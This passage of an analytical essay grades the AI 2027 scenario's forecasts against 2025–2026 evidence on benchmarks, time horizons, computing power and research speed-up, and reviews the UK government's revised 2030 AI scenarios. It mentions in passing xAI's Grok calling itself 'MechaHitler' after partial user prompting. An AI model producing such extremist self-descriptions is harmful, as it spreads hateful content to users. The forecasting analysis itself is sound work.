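The coding benchmark was the clearest miss. The best score started at 72% and rose 2.5 percentage points, while the scenario predicted a rise of 13. Flaws in the benchmark may explain part of the shortfall. *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI found many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

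The grade for time horizons depends on which curve one uses. The curve the team published for the expected path contained an error. The pace was 0.66 against that curve and 1.04 against a central path from the team's April 2025 model. The 1.04 figure is a better test of the model, but the 0.66 figure is fairer to readers, who had seen only the faulty curve.

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. As predicted, companies advertised agents as personal assistants that could order food or book a trip, and these agents struggled to find users, while coding agents spread quickly. Some other predictions were easy to get right. For example, the description of how companies train a model to follow written rules was already true when the scenario came out, as they acknowledge. They also predicted that there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023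 and 2024 unless users provoked them. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and they couldn't decide whether this counted against the prediction, because users had partly prompted it.

### From a slower pace to new dates

Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They averaged the predictions within each category and then combined the categories, which gave 58–66%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so averaging individually gives computing power nearly half the weight.

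They had good reason to prefer categories, because they are less sure what a given amount of computing power will achieve than how much there will be. But publishing a weighting rule with the scenario would have prevented any suspicion that they chose the weighting to suit the results.

Dividing the scenario's timings by the pace gives new dates. In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence runs from about 21 to 33 months after April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would start after 21 ÷ 0.65 = 32 months and end after 33 ÷ 0.65 = 51 months. The table gives the results for the other averages.

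| Pace | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| 65% | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The calculation assumes that the world is following the scenario's path and will keep moving at the same fraction of its pace until the end. It therefore stretches the takeoff from 12 months to about 19, although nobody has observed any of it. If AI systems built with today's methods can't automate research, the true delay could be decades, and the data from 2025 might look the same.

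The authors didn't fully accept the constant pace either. They expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and adjusting for this moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo's own median for automated coding at the time was 2029, with superintelligence about a year later. Lifland's was in the early 2030s, with superintelligence about two years later.

### The arguments over speed

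Critics pointed out that the average hides the measure most important to the story, how much AI speeds up the software side of AI research. The newsletter Second Thoughts (2026) noted that the authors themselves had given this "uplift" a score of 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the score was low mainly because they now think AI was less useful in April 2025 than they had believed. The growth since then was close to what they had expected.

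Their reply makes a real difference to the dates. Suppose AI added 5% to the speed of research in April 2025 instead of 10%, and this contribution doubles every five months. Every later level then arrives five months late. Dividing by a pace of 17%, by contrast, would turn a two-year wait into almost twelve years. (The 5%, 10% and five months are invented.)

But the lower starting point still counts against the forecast, because the authors misjudged the present. The evidence available by early 2026 on how much AI speeds up coding was mixed. In a randomised trial by METR, open-source developers took longer over their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Anthropic's technical staff, asked more recently, gave a median estimate that AI doubled their coding speed.

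A more technical dispute concerns the curve used to extend time horizons. If the horizon doubles every five months, it grows exponentially. If each doubling also takes 10% less time than the one before, it grows faster than exponentially, and the total time for infinitely many doublings is finite:

5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months.

After three doublings the two curves are only about a month and a half apart, so early data can hardly tell them apart. After eleven doublings, enough to go from one hour to a working year, the exponential curve has taken 55 months and the faster one 34. The faster curve also reaches infinity after 50 months whether the horizon starts at one minute or one hour, which makes its later part hard to take literally. (The figures are again invented, but the scenario's forecasting model includes curves of both kinds.)

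Asked about this, Kokotajlo and colleagues said that they gave some probability to each curve, that newer models were already above the exponential trend, and that they had mostly finished writing before METR published its graph. There is also a reason to expect faster growth, since someone who can manage a year-long project may need few new skills for a two-year one. But that doesn't determine how much shorter each doubling should be, which strongly affects the forecast.

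### What outsiders concluded

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, was the most cautious contributor to the original timelines forecast for *AI 2027*. A year later, the company's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) described an "unnerving number of parallels" between the scenario and real events. In the scenario, training an AI system to code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, an ability that came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic gave the model to only about 40 organisations, much as OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional AI company, keeps a dangerous model to itself.

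Some of the parallels are loose. For example, FutureSearch compares OpenBrain's sidelining of individual employees who sympathise with AI safety to the US government's decision to label Anthropic, a whole company, a supply-chain risk. It also noted that China had been much less visible than in the scenario. A reader who looks for matches in a long story will find some, and FutureSearch admits it can't measure how many details were right. It moved its median for superhuman coders by only one year, from 2032 to 2031, so it evidently didn't treat the parallels as strong evidence about timing.

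An independent tracker follows 53 of the scenario's claims. In spring 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track and 4 as behind. Another 13 were "emerging" and 9 were not yet testable. The 27 claims that were confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track make up 51% of all the claims but 87% of the 31 with a clear status, so both supporters and critics of the scenario could cite the tracker.

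According to the tracker, risks were arriving before the abilities that were supposed to produce them. For example, the kind of hacking the scenario expects in early 2027 arrived about a year early, while coding scores and computing power lagged. But hacking is itself an ability, so it may be more accurate to say that the scenario got the order of abilities wrong. That error would still matter to a government that was waiting for coding scores to rise before it prepared for cyberattacks.

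### From April to December 2026

In January 2026 newspapers reported that the forecast dates had moved back, under headlines such as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought the dates forward again. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project's milestone for automated coding, went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

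New measurements explain much of this change. Time horizons had been growing faster than expected, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also reduced the time horizon needed for automated coding from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling every four months, this lower requirement brings the date forward by about six months. So perhaps a third of Kokotajlo's shift came from a new judgement about what the milestone requires.

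In August the team graded the scenario again and put progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Some of the rise may come from the choice of predictions, because the team had dropped the old benchmark claims from mid-2025, where reality was furthest behind. The new grading also found a clear miss, because the team saw no sign that the Chinese government had brought the country's AI projects together and given them priority, as it has by mid-2026 in the scenario. The AI Futures Project also added two forecasting methods, based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up coding, partly because people disagreed strongly about the shape of the time-horizon curve.

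The most important new evidence on the central claim of *AI 2027* is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. In *AI 2027*, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026.

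The two figures measure different things, since METR estimated how fast the models improve and the scenario describes the speed of one part of the research. METR's estimate also covers only one company, which redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even so, the acceleration that the rest of the scenario depends on seems to have begun at about the predicted time. Research speeds up in the scenario too, so this acceleration doesn't mean that reality is catching up with it.

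Revenue is harder to judge than it was a year ago. The scenario gives the leading company $55 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. Fortune (December 2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, puts OpenAI's at about $50 billion, roughly unchanged in two months. Axios (October 2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that an earlier figure of $70 billion included the full value of sales through partners, which is how Anthropic counts them. OpenAI is well ahead of the scenario if those sales are counted in full, but slightly behind if they are not. A grader would also have to decide whether OpenAI is still the leading company.

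By spring, Lifland considered valuations to have nearly caught up with the $1 trillion that the scenario gives for April 2026. The year-end figure is much higher, but the authors have given it as both $2.5 trillion and $3 trillion.

The time horizon may no longer be usable as a test. A central path from the 2025 model reaches 120 hours, or about three working weeks, by the end of 2026, at an 80% success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes in May. To reach 120 hours from there, it would have to double about every six weeks, which is very unlikely. Even if it did, nobody could confirm it, because METR's current tasks can't reliably measure a time horizon that long.

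### How the UK government revised its scenarios

The UK government's scenarios describe 2030, so it is too early to grade them fully. But the government compared its 2026 set with its 2023 set, and the changes show which assumptions its analysts dropped.

| 2023 scenario | Closest 2026 scenario | Changes in scores, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Access from 1 to 2, adoption from 2 to 1 |
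| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability from 3 to 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption from 3 to 5 |
| AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | Safety from 4 to 1, global cooperation from 2 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | Augmented Growth, a new scenario, takes its place |

(Slow Burn scores 2 for access in this comparison but 3 in the scenario itself.)

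The change of name from "AI Disappoints" is the most revealing revision. The analysts now consider it unlikely that AI will "conclusively disappoint", even if the highest capabilities take longer to arrive. The capability scale has also shifted, so Open Frontier's lower score doesn't mean they expect weaker AI. A score of 1 on the 2026 scale describes systems substantially more capable than those available when the report came out.

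Other revisions correct inconsistencies in the 2023 set. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", AI displaced many workers although adoption scored only 3, and the analysts decided that so much displacement would require many more companies to use AI. They could have found this problem in 2023 without any new data.

### When reality overtakes the lowest scenario

Advances in mathematics have already seriously tested the 2026 scenarios. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both assume the lowest capability level for 2030, at which AI systems support scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs or learn continuously once deployed". Within six months of the report's publication on 15 June 2026, AI had solved several famous mathematical problems.

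In early November a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, on the limits of quantum computers. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reports that the system found the proof on the third day of a run. On 2 December Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's internal models found the argument. An internal OpenAI model's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture followed two days later and is described in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026).

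People still run the systems and check the results, so one could defend the report by arguing that the systems don't work "autonomously". But the breakthrough in mathematics is finding the argument, and human mathematicians also rely on others to check their proofs. The stricter verdict also fits the report's own descriptions, which list mathematics among the fields where AI far outperforms experts in the middle trajectory but not in the slowest one.

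The lowest level isn't wrong in every respect. Mathematics is unusually easy to check by computer, so success there doesn't prove that AI can run a laboratory or plan a biology research programme. The results also don't settle whether AI systems can learn continuously after release. Slow Burn's account of cautious employers, legal limits and public opposition could still come true with much more capable AI, though it would then be a scenario about slow adoption.

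The result is surprising because the lowest level already allowed for much progress. In both scenarios that use it, progress slows only after 2028, so the analysts had assumed at least two more years of advances. Yet AI overtook part of the description in less than six months. A lower bound should therefore be set well above what the public can see on the day of publication, especially since companies may have more capable systems that they haven't released. It should also be easy to replace, with a date for the next review and a rule for holding that review earlier after a major breakthrough.

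A lower bound defined by what AI systems "cannot" do fails with the first counterexample, even in one narrow field. A measured level, such as the share of research problems in each of several sciences that AI systems solve without help, would hold up better. Analysts could then raise the bound for mathematics and leave it unchanged for biology.

AI exceeding the lowest scenario in a set doesn't show that the whole set was too cautious. A claim that AI won't be able to do something by the end of 2030 can be proved wrong as soon as AI does it, but a claim that it will can't be proved wrong until the year is over. The first errors to appear will therefore nearly always be underestimates, even if the highest scenario later turns out to be far too high.
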